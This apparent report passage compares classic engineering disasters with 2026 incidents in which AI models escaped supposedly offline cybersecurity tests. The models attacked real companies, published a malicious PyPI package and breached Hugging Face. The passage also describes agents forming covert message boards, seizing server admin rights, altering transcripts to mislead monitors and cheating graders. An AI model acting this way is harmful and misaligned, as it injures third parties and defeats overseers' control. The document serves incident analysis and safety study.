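Feynman found a similar drift in the shuttle's main engines, which did not cause the accident. At first, NASA appears to have required two sample engines to each run without failure for twice the time it wanted to certify. Later it applied the rule to parts instead of whole engines. When cracks turned up in turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit for the blades at 1,375 seconds, which removed the factor of two. Some later experiments produced cracks at 1,150 seconds. Some argued that a crack didn't count as a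 failure unless the blade broke, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman conceded that this might be right if cracks always grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them, but nobody knew whether they did.

Feynman wrote that NASA's management exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy", perhaps to impress others. Vaughan argued instead that managers and engineers mostly followed the rules and sincerely believed they had dealt with the risk. If Vaughan is right, replacing the managers with more honest ones would not have helped much. Other writers have since used Vaughan's theory to explain the Nimrod accident and the way companies release AI products.

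### Warnings that people misread and warnings that never came

Normalization of deviance requires repeated warnings that people notice, discuss and persuade themselves to accept. If an organisation treats a failure as impossible, it may have no instrument that could produce a warning, so this process never starts. The organisation could review every reported anomaly honestly and still be surprised by the failure, because no sign of it was ever reported.

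Challenger is a clear case of misread warnings. NASA had inspected the seals after earlier flights and knew about the erosion.

Ariane 5 is the clear case of a failure without warning. Ariane 4's flights could not have revealed the problem, because on that rocket the number stayed within its limit. Nobody ran the one kind of test that would have revealed it, so there were no bad results to explain away before the rocket was lost. Of the earlier cases, this is the closest to what happened in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, where nobody knew that the connection was open.

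In the Nimrod case, officials received a written warning in 1998 and dismissed it. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* mentions earlier incidents that should have served as a "wake up call". Without trend monitoring, nobody could see whether leaks were becoming more common, which made it easier to treat each incident as isolated.

The Therac-25's operators came to treat its faults as normal. One clinic had an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and the operator in Tyler testified that she had stopped reacting to malfunctions. Her instructors had told her that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible. AECL, the manufacturer, denied that overdoses had occurred, whereas NASA had acknowledged O-ring erosion and argued that a small amount was tolerable. The dose display seemed to support AECL's denial because the sensors could not measure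 a dose that large. The patients' burns were the only reliable sign of an overdose, and AECL's claim that overdoses were impossible gave it a reason to look for another cause.

The remedies differ too. NASA could have set its criteria before each flight and given someone outside the project the power to enforce them. That would not have saved Ariane 5, because its engineers needed to run the test they had left out.

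### What a collection of disasters can show

These four cases are famous because they ended badly. If a reactor's designers correctly dismiss a failure as impossible, it never happens and nobody writes an inquiry report about it. A person who reads only accident reports will therefore find that every impossibility claim in them was false, whether one in ten such claims across engineering is false or one in 100,000.

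Claims that a failure cannot happen usually go unrecorded when they prove correct, but the Ariane 5 case includes a few. The engineers left three variables unprotected for similar reasons, and only one of them caused the loss of the rocket. The same reasoning had worked well for Ariane 4. Engineers who leave out a protection are often right, though these cases are far too few to estimate how often such claims fail.

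Hindsight also makes the decisive warning look more obvious than it was. The Ariane board acknowledged that reviewers in a programme of that size deal successfully with thousands of problems and potential failures, and that design errors of this kind are not easy to detect. An investigator who knows the outcome can go straight to the unprotected variable that caused the failure. The 1998 warning about the Nimrod fleet was mainly about staffing and morale and did not predict a fire in a particular compartment.

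Some of the evidence avoids this problem because people wrote it down beforehand. AECL's fault tree dates from 1983, two years before the first overdose, and its letters denying that an overdose was possible date from the period of the accidents. NASA described a probability as "necessarily very close to 1.0" in a February 1985 document, eleven months before the loss of Challenger.

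## Test environments that were believed to be offline

Anthropic's supposedly offline tests ran in environments built by Irregular, a company that leading AI developers hire to test models before release. In July 2026, Anthropic found three break-ins, the earliest from April. OpenAI, Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also reached the internet from Irregular's tests and broken into real systems.

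Most of the evidence was easy to find once someone looked for it. Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and had identified the three incidents by July 24.

### What the models did when their targets looked real

In each test, Claude had to find a piece of text hidden on a fictional company's machine. According to Anthropic, each run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the models had plenty of time to notice signs that their targets were real.

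In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target and attacked a real one instead. The fictional target shared a name with a real company's website. In all four runs, the model's written reasoning eventually acknowledged that the system was real, but the model carried on, and in two it argued that the company must be part of the exercise. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic wrote in a later summary that the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. When researchers re-ran parts of the transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

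Early in a test run, Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python, would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided that its environment was staged, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026, and published the package. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In re-runs with clearer evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but mostly acted as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

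An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was a full replica. It scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company. It later realised that the machine it had entered was unrelated to the exercise and stopped. Stopping may have been luck, because the model continued the attack in most re-runs.

In the fourth incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has not yet studied that run in the same depth.

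In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because, it said, the models had believed the prompt. It withdrew that reading in September. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and that it should not have inferred Claude's beliefs solely from what Claude wrote. The prompt's false statement therefore explains less than it first seemed to. Mythos 5 could use that statement to dismiss contrary evidence, but Opus 4.7 kept going after accepting that its target was real. Anthropic still believes none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

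### How the claim passed from vendor to model

The claim that the environments had no internet access passed from Irregular, which built them, to Anthropic, which put it in a prompt, and then to Claude, which acted on the prompt. Neither company has described checking the claim at any point.

It isn't clear what Irregular, the testing firm, told Anthropic about the network. Anthropic blamed both a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, which suggests that the two companies had different ideas of how the environment should be set up, and a "misconfiguration" of the machines, which suggests that they agreed but somebody got a setting wrong. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) carries a correction attributing the open connection to a misunderstanding. Irregular called the access unintentional in its postmortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, but also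 argued that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access. It promised a clearer process for agreeing with customers on each test's setup and assumptions.

If Irregular ran some tests online and others offline, a customer had reason to ask which kind it was getting. But most of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations are offline, and this is stated in their prompts. That statement was usually true, much as the limit on horizontal velocity had been true for Ariane 4, and Anthropic had no process for checking it in each new environment.

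Anthropic also relied on the false claim instead of setting limits in its prompts on where Claude could look for the hidden text. Someone who believes a model cannot reach outside systems has little reason to forbid it from attacking them. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone online at all if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope.

In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, some agents acted against real people and organisations, even though the prompt identified the networks they could attack and named several systems as off limits. The institute had given the agents internet access without explicitly telling them how they could use it, and it considers that omission a possible contributing cause.

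The research model is the only participant known to have tested, before the break-ins were discovered, whether its surroundings were real. Its prompt had already given it an answer, and the model misread most of what it found.

### Why nobody noticed for months

An open connection causes no trouble until a model uses it. According to Irregular, the models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs. They had a target there and no reason to look elsewhere. Thousands of uneventful runs were therefore weak evidence that the environment was sealed, because hardly any of them tested whether it was.

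At least two of Anthropic's incidents began with a problem in the exercise. Opus 4.7 had difficulty reaching its simulated target, and the research model could not reach its target at all. The testers had assumed both that the environment was closed and that the exercise worked. If models look for another route when an exercise is broken, then broken exercises are the most likely to expose an open connection. Anthropic acknowledged that it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within its scope.

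Reviewing a sample of transcripts afterwards, as Anthropic did for most evaluations, was a poor way to catch a handful of bad runs. If reviewers take a random share *f* of the transcripts, and an incident appears in *k* of them, the chance that the sample contains at least one is

$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

Anthropic did not give the size of its sample. A 10% sample would have had a 34% chance of including at least one of the four runs with the Opus 4.7 incident, but only a 10% chance for each of the other two incidents in the July disclosure. The chance of including any of the six runs would have been 47%. The reviewer, human or automated, would also have had to recognise the problem. Irregular reported that the incidents usually began late in a run, often after hundreds of turns, so someone who read only the opening would usually have missed them.

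The schedule left little time for careful reading. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run at least thousands of simulations across several models. A 34-hour run uses nearly half of even the longer period.

Irregular also argued that these tests are hard to monitor, because a model in a hacking exercise is supposed to attack things and ordinary security tools flag much of its legitimate work. The company compared looking for incidents to finding a needle in "a highly suspicious haystack", and put their rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations.

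This is a reasonable defence of a monitor that reads the model's actions and fails to tell a real attack from a simulated one. It is a weaker defence of missing the connection. In an environment that is supposed to be offline, any traffic to an outside address shows that something is wrong, whether or not the traffic looks like an attack. Anthropic wrote that it and Irregular could both have reviewed network logs more thoroughly, and that checking every path to the internet before the tests would have helped. Such a check is relatively simple, but it looks pointless to anyone who is sure that there is no path. (It would be less simple in an environment where Irregular allowed some internet access on purpose.)

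PyPI's automated security systems removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour, long before either company noticed the problem. PyPI had built its defences on the assumption that strangers would upload malicious code, as any public software registry must. The removal came too late to prevent harm, because 15 systems had already run the package, and it did not lead anyone to trace the package to the test.

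### The same tester at OpenAI, Meta and Google

On July 29, two days after Anthropic notified Irregular, Irregular told OpenAI about an incident involving OpenAI's models. The account in OpenAI (2026) closely resembles Anthropic's. The models had also been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them, and one broke into a real website that shared a name with the fictional target. It then found and used credentials for the site. Irregular identified no effects beyond the site's own data.

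Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company. Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) attributes the model's unintended internet access to an error by Meta's testing partner. In a letter to Meta, the Office of US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and questioned whether Meta had adequate containment and real-time detection. The office also asked how the company authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

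Google's case became public last. On September 18, the company confirmed that Gemini models had broken into the systems of three companies during a test by Irregular in May. The software developer Willison (2026), quoting a *Wall Street Journal* report, writes that Google had known since July but chose not to disclose the break-ins until the newspaper contacted it. Google's reasons were that the model had not harmed the companies and had ended each intrusion as soon as it determined that the system was real. Kerns (2026) adds in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Gemini reportedly retrieved no information. Google told the affected organisations and revised its testing procedures, according to Free Press Journal's *Gemini Autonomously Hacked Three Real Companies During Google's Cybersecurity Test*.

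| Developer | What its models broke into | When | Made public | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Systems of three organisations, and outside systems in a fourth incident | January 2026, and from April 2026 | July 30 (fourth incident: September 9) | Anthropic's own review |
| OpenAI | One website | Not stated | August 4 | OpenAI's announcement, after a notice from Irregular |
| Meta | One company | Not stated | August 5 | A report by the news site The Information |
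| Google | Three companies | May 2026 | September 18 | Questions from the *Wall Street Journal* |

If Gemini did stop each time, it behaved better than most of the Claude models. But Google has given only a brief account, and Anthropic's first account of what its models believed did not hold up after six weeks of closer study.

Google's reasons for staying quiet concern the harm its model did, but even a harmless break-in proves that the test environment was open, which is what other developers most needed to know. Those developers may have lost little in practice, because Irregular was already contacting customers by the end of July. The public was worse off, because a reader in early August could have counted three affected developers and taken the silence of the others as reassurance. The Record reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that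 Irregular had declined to say whether any more of its clients were affected.

The victim counts in the table can't be added up, because some of the victims may be the same organisation, attacked by models from competing developers. Irregular wrote that models from a few of its customers targeted the same real domain, which shared a name with its fictional company.

The Next Web (2026) described the cases as a "single point of failure in how frontier models get tested". Several developers used the same tester and inherited the same open connection, much as Ariane 5's backup guidance unit ran the same software as the primary unit and failed in the same way. Hiring an outside firm can give a developer a more independent view of what its model can do, but it doesn't provide an independent check of the firm's own network unless the developer or someone else inspects it.

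### Irregular's account and its critics

Irregular's postmortem, published in August, focuses on the fictional company whose name matched a real domain. The test measured whether a model could help a malicious employee access sensitive company data. Irregular usually checks that an invented name doesn't belong to a real company or website, but it missed this one. It blamed "human oversight" and said the domain was not widely known. The instructions gave the model the simulated target's internal addresses, but in a few runs the model targeted the real domain instead.

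The postmortem treats the developers' disclosures as one underlying problem from "a single evaluation scenario" and describes them as not materially separate incidents. This seems inconsistent with Anthropic's account, in which the three incidents in the July disclosure each involved a different fictional scenario. Only the Opus 4.7 incident depended on the shared name. A perfect name check would not have stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its package or the research model from scanning thousands of real targets. The incidents had an open internet connection in common, and the postmortem gives much less detail about how it came to be open.

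The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes security experts who criticised the postmortem. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He also noted that Irregular had offered three explanations for the matching name: somebody made a mistake, the domain was too obscure to find, and new domains can appear after a test is written. The explanations call for different remedies. Checking names again before each run helps if the domain is new, but not if the original check was careless. Justin Elze of the security firm TrustedSec said that monitoring such tests is "essentially the job they're supposed to be performing".

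One of the criticisms, The Record's suggestion that Irregular may have contradicted itself on manual review, seems unfair. Irregular called manual review insufficient "though still necessary", which is consistent with its promise to do much more of it.

Woodward complained more broadly that the postmortem contained no dates, no named people responsible for the fixes and no criteria for judging them, so "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". Outside readers could later check one of Irregular's statements, that it had timed the postmortem to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". Google did not comment publicly until September.

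Irregular also stressed that no model had escaped from a sandbox or done anything sophisticated, as quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). It is right that no model escaped, since the models went through an open path. But this is less reassuring than it might seem, because if a sophisticated attack had been necessary, a team could at least say that its barrier had stopped weaker models. Here the barrier was missing, and only the models' behaviour kept most runs inside the test.

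An independent review could settle some of these questions. By September 9, Anthropic had signed an agreement with METR, an evaluation organisation, to investigate all four incidents over an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR was to have wide access to transcripts, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with it. If the eight weeks began on September 9, when the agreement was announced, they ended on November 4.

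As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published findings from the promised investigation of the break-ins. It has published separate reviews of Anthropic's work. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section of the company's August risk report in October, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on November 5. Most of what is known about the break-ins comes from Anthropic and Irregular, the two companies whose arrangements failed. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its interpretation of that run.

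### Visa applications from a test with live internet access

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had also misused government websites during testing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the agents submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. A different model sent a made-up homicide report to the Philadelphia police. The *New York Times*, quoted by Willison, cited two people with knowledge of the incidents who said that all 20 applications were incomplete and the department had not processed them.

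Anthropic knew the models had live web access in these tests, but its assumption about what they would do with it was wrong. According to *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026), the agents turned to the real visa site after their practice environments failed to load. If so, the incident began much like two of the break-ins, with a model that could not reach the target its testers had prepared.

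Nineteen of the applications date from August, after Anthropic had disclosed the break-ins and while it was tightening its evaluations. Checking that closed environments are offline does not make tests that are meant to be online any safer. Anthropic told US officials about the activity in early October, about five months after the first application. A White House task force responded with a "not optional" requirement that AI companies immediately disclose unauthorised behaviour by their agents.

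The UK AI Security Institute also knew that its agents were online, and it noticed their behaviour much sooner. Its evaluation began on July 25. According to OpenAI, the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. Knowing about the connection may have helped, but the visa applications took longer to discover even though that connection was also known. The institute's search was also easier, because there were 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts, compared with six bad runs among the 141,006 in Anthropic's first review.

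## Warnings before the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Nobody is known to have checked that Irregular's tests were offline, but OpenAI says it had "tested and validated" the environment from which its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Its staff also had three warnings. They saw agents reach the internet in late May, traced an alert to a cybersecurity evaluation on June 27, and found a compromised server on July 5. They restarted the evaluations on July 7.

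### What the design assumed

OpenAI gave each agent its own container, an isolated environment with ordinary tools such as a command line. It controlled the container's network access separately and switched off internet access for many tasks. In most settings, it also intended the agents to work alone, with no way to contact one another.

The agents still had to install software. To keep them away from public download sites, OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a JFrog service that fetches and stores software packages. Artifactory could reach the internet, and many agents shared one login for it.

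"No internet access" therefore meant no *direct* access, which the agents in the incident never had. To conclude that they could not reach the outside world, OpenAI also had to assume that Artifactory would do nothing but fetch packages for them. The isolation of the agents from one another looked like a separate barrier, but it depended on Artifactory too, because an agent that can store a file in a shared place can leave a message there. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) notes that Artifactory isn't explicitly designed to stop its users from communicating.

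Testing could easily have missed the flaws that let agents onto the internet in July, because nobody knew about them yet. Agents left the first messages, however, with the login OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any flaw. A tester would probably have managed to pass a note from one agent to another if anyone had thought to try.

### Late May: a team sees agents online

The messages began during training on May 12, when an agent could not download a file it needed and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. The next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the service into a message board. By May 26, agents had used Artifactory to reach the internet, partly by using information from the board.

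Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of disallowed internet access. Both barriers had failed more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI doesn't identify the team or anyone it told, or explain what the team concluded. It says only that the "broader containment and alignment implications" were not yet understood.

The team could not tell from what it saw how common the behaviour was. OpenAI measured that only after July, by searching old records. But one confirmed case was enough to disprove the claim that agents could not get online. OpenAI was relying on that claim when it ran cybersecurity tests without its usual safeguards, and by late June it was running such tests with the same package service.

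### June 27: the evaluation continues

One of those tests, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted staff to scanning inside the research network.

The responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and recognised that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not have to stop.

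OpenAI gives no reasons for that advice. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to scan systems, so the activity may have looked like a normal part of the test. But these agents were scanning OpenAI's own research network, when their task was to attack a particular program. Anthropic's reviewers dismissed some of their alerts as false, whereas OpenAI's staff accepted that the behaviour was real and let it continue, much as NASA's managers had with the eroded O-rings.

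They apparently did not know that the agents had administrator control, because investigators did not report signs of it until July 5. The agents kept that control for about eight days.

### July 5 to 7: repair and restart

Late on July 4, the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it went offline. After an alert the next day, responders found an unauthorised account and other changes that showed an administrator-level compromise. They shut the service down, revoked the agents' credentials and told JFrog about the flaw. On July 6 they brought up a rebuilt version, which no longer gave new research workloads the shared login and blocked the known route to administrator control.

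The leaders of the response knew that agents had compromised a server. According to OpenAI, they did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Yet the June 27 responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and the team in May had seen an agent using it. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how this happened.

The rebuild erased the messages as a side effect, but it could not remove what the models had learned. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the later attack while the first board and the internet access were available. The company believes that training reinforced the habit of using improvised channels.

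The responders had treated the compromise as a break-in through a particular entry point, which they closed. Artifactory still stood between the agents and the internet. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, which may have made the repair look sound. OpenAI approved a restart on July 7, and the first runs in METR's data began at about 21:00 UTC. Roughly three hours later, an agent reached a public website. By the evening of July 8, agents had set up new message boards.

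### July 8 to 20: the intrusion and the connection

OpenAI describes no alert from its own systems between July 5 and July 19. During those two weeks, agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. From July 11 to 13, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI did not knowingly stop the attack. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12. METR could not determine why, though it suspects an outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

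Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attackers had reached any of OpenAI's data. The people who asked evidently did not know that the attackers were OpenAI's own agents.

On July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory's credentials. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and started shutting down the runs about five and a half hours after the alert, but saw no link to Hugging Face. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and had seen the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

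The alert that led to this discovery was about a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. If the agents had stopped after attacking Hugging Face, OpenAI might have had to learn of its role from the victim.

### What METR and Redwood could examine

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning.

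At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, selected with a simple search for agents that touched the board. To test how complete the larger set was, the investigators took 100 random messages and looked for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although parts of many transcripts were missing.

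OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 used the board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of the internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

METR discloses several limits on this work. OpenAI set the dates it covered, June 26 to July 13, and could redact anything that was not public. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. The investigators could not query the research model and saw only one transcript from before the July rebuild. They also acknowledge that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing choices.

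The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The copies made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR found no case of the model lying in its analysis but is not confident that it would have noticed one.

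The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident. METR can therefore support the account of what the agents did in July, but not what staff knew in May and June. OpenAI is the main source for that earlier period.

### The monitoring that did not cover these tests

OpenAI already monitored its models' chains of thought, but according to its technical report, this monitoring had focused on staff using models to write code rather than on research workloads. The company's shorter account adds that it also monitored many of its main training runs. Neither document makes clear whether those included the runs in which the message board began. The monitors did not run on the July evaluations.

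OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents openly discussed attacks, cheating and ways to fool the grader in the messages and reasoning that METR read.

The estimate still comes from a favourable test, because OpenAI made it after studying the incident and using what it learned to improve how its monitoring detects this kind of behaviour. The estimate also doesn't include a false alarm rate. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 runs, staff would get 200 false pages.

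Responders found that the June 27 alert was real but let the run continue. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the June responders would have had to pause the run if the alert had been rated that severe.

A much cruder check might also have worked. A small sample would probably have missed the break-ins in Anthropic's tests, but at OpenAI the misbehaviour was far more common. If the company launched 50,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board made up 2.4% of them, and a random sample of 100 transcripts would have had a

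$$1-(1-0.024)^{100}\approx 0.91$$

chance of including at least one. (The 50,000 is a guess, as OpenAI withheld the exact number.) The reviewer would have needed software to search the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

Any monitor that reads transcripts also depends on their accuracy. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which agents had made the record differ from what they ran. All the cases it found were small tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. However, OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The monitors may use different records from the ones METR received, but neither organisation explains the difference. The agents did not alter the record of their reasoning, and the transcripts showed the steps they took to prepare the deception.

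### The assumption that the tasks could be solved

OpenAI's testers also relied on an assumption that had nothing to do with networks, namely that an agent could finish its task by legitimate means. For many tasks this was doubtful. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and before the incident none of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of them. Those 198 were 22% of the test, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had:

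$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700}\approx 47.$$

The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be attacked through the flaw the agent is supposed to use. They included these programs because it is difficult to tell in advance whether a flaw can be exploited. An unsolved task may therefore be impossible, or it may just be hard, and a test of a model's limits needs some tasks that no model can solve yet.

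That estimate is higher than the 22% of tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved, probably because OpenAI's grader checked only whether an agent had found the right hidden text, not how it found it. A model could then have got the right answer to an impossible task by some unintended method. If so, more tasks were broken than OpenAI's records suggested, and some of the recorded successes were not real.

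The agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way, but OpenAI had never implemented this check. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the check.

Impossible tasks had already caused trouble in training. The first note on the message board came from an agent whose task depended on a file it could not get. Four days earlier, an agent had tried to break through Artifactory because its spreadsheet task relied on online documents it could not open. OpenAI had not meant to set impossible tasks, but says faults in its systems and the large number of tasks make it hard to ensure that every one can be solved as intended.

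Training sometimes rewarded the agents for going out of bounds. OpenAI describes one agent that had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, using a page that offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine, changed the timestamp and received a reward. Later searches showed that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that helped produce the research model.

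The model's developers had also trained it to be persistent, and some agents had budgets that let them work for days. Agents that were allowed to reason more were more likely to end up on the message board. This fits at least two of Anthropic's incidents, in which a model that had trouble reaching its target looked for another.

OpenAI could have looked for this problem in its own records before the July tests. The results would have shown which agents were most likely to get stuck, and therefore which runs to watch or cut short, though not which of the 198 tasks were impossible.

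### What later searches found

OpenAI's agents had disturbed outside systems before the Hugging Face attack. In early September, researchers reported that AI agents had been editing disused public wikis, and OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own.

On September 11, three of those researchers published *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026). It describes how agents submitted more than 2,000 packages on May 11 and 12 to RubyGems, the public registry for the Ruby programming language. The registry's staff closed it to new users for four days. Security companies were puzzled about the motive because the packages collected public information from British local government websites. Some packages also tried to steal users' access keys, but the researchers don't know whether they succeeded.

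Kitts and colleagues had only the packages as evidence, not OpenAI's records. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, but anyone could have chosen those names. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, a blog post that takes its title from the report, Willison (2026) finds it more convincing that these agents used similar tricks to the wiki agents and fetched similar files. OpenAI was looking into the report by September 15, according to Kovacs (2026) in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*.

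If the researchers are right, people outside OpenAI noticed its agents about two weeks before its internal team did in late May. These outsiders could not tell whose agents they were and took them for ordinary attackers. The researchers also reported that OpenAI had not told RubyGems it was responsible. Willison sees two possible explanations, both bad: either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own logs, or it had found it and kept quiet.

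The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites. Greig's *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026) reports that the foundation found unapproved edits and failed attempts to misuse a note-taking tool, all by agents it believes OpenAI operated. Almost all the edits were tests on pages that ordinary readers don't see. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) adds that the agents' traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May, and that the foundation found no sign that anyone had compromised its data.

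The Australian case was more serious. On June 18, an OpenAI research model got into a restricted portal for statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It opened both public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any individual's records. The company told the responsible government agency on September 10, twelve weeks after the breach, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The government made the case public later that month, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company's response. Messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) point to delays within the government as well.

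The June 18 intrusion happened nine days before on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue. Nothing published suggests that the staff knew about it. If they had, they would have judged the odd traffic on an internal network knowing that the agents came from a company whose models had already entered a government system.

OpenAI had meanwhile paused part of the training of its newest models to strengthen its security, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. On September 16 it disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour found during training or evaluation over the previous months. NPR's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) describes one in which an unreleased model wrote instructions in its own notes to disregard its normal limits. In another, an agent uploaded files to the internet without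 asking the user. The company also announced a framework for tracking and disclosing such cases. According to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026), the framework includes a new process for raising safety issues internally, which might have given the team in May a clearer way to report what it had seen.

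## Claims about a model that expire as models improve

"No internet access" is a claim about machines that someone can check by inspecting them. Developers also rely on claims about the model itself, such as the claim that it lacks the skill to carry out a serious cyberattack. Such a claim can be correct when made and wrong a year later, even if nobody made a mistake.

### How an inability argument works

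*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments a developer could make that an AI system is safe: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures would prevent it from causing one, it is trustworthy enough not to cause one, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on inability at first and to need the other arguments, in roughly that order, as systems became more powerful.

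An inability argument starts with a red team, people who play the attacker and list the ways the system, or someone using it, could cause a particular harm if nothing restricted it. Testing directly whether a system can build a weapon would be dangerous, so the red team designs proxy tasks, which are safe tests that any system capable of the real thing should pass. For example, evaluators might test whether a system could gain power on its own by asking it to set up an account on a website that pays for small jobs. The developer also trains the system on examples of people doing these tasks, in case it has abilities that ordinary prompting does not bring out. If the system still fails, the developer concludes that it could not cause the harm.

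A red team will not think of everything, and users may later build better tools around the model. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to show a margin of safety by also testing easier versions of the dangerous task. A model that fails even a much easier version is probably far from becoming dangerous.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out such an argument for cyberattacks. It begins with the easiest ways to cause serious harm, because a model that cannot help with those probably cannot help with harder ones either. In the main example, a "technical non-expert" wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, and the developer claims that the model would not raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". To support the claim, evaluators give the model two sets of security puzzles, one on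 finding weaknesses and one on exploiting them, and compare its scores with those of people at each level.

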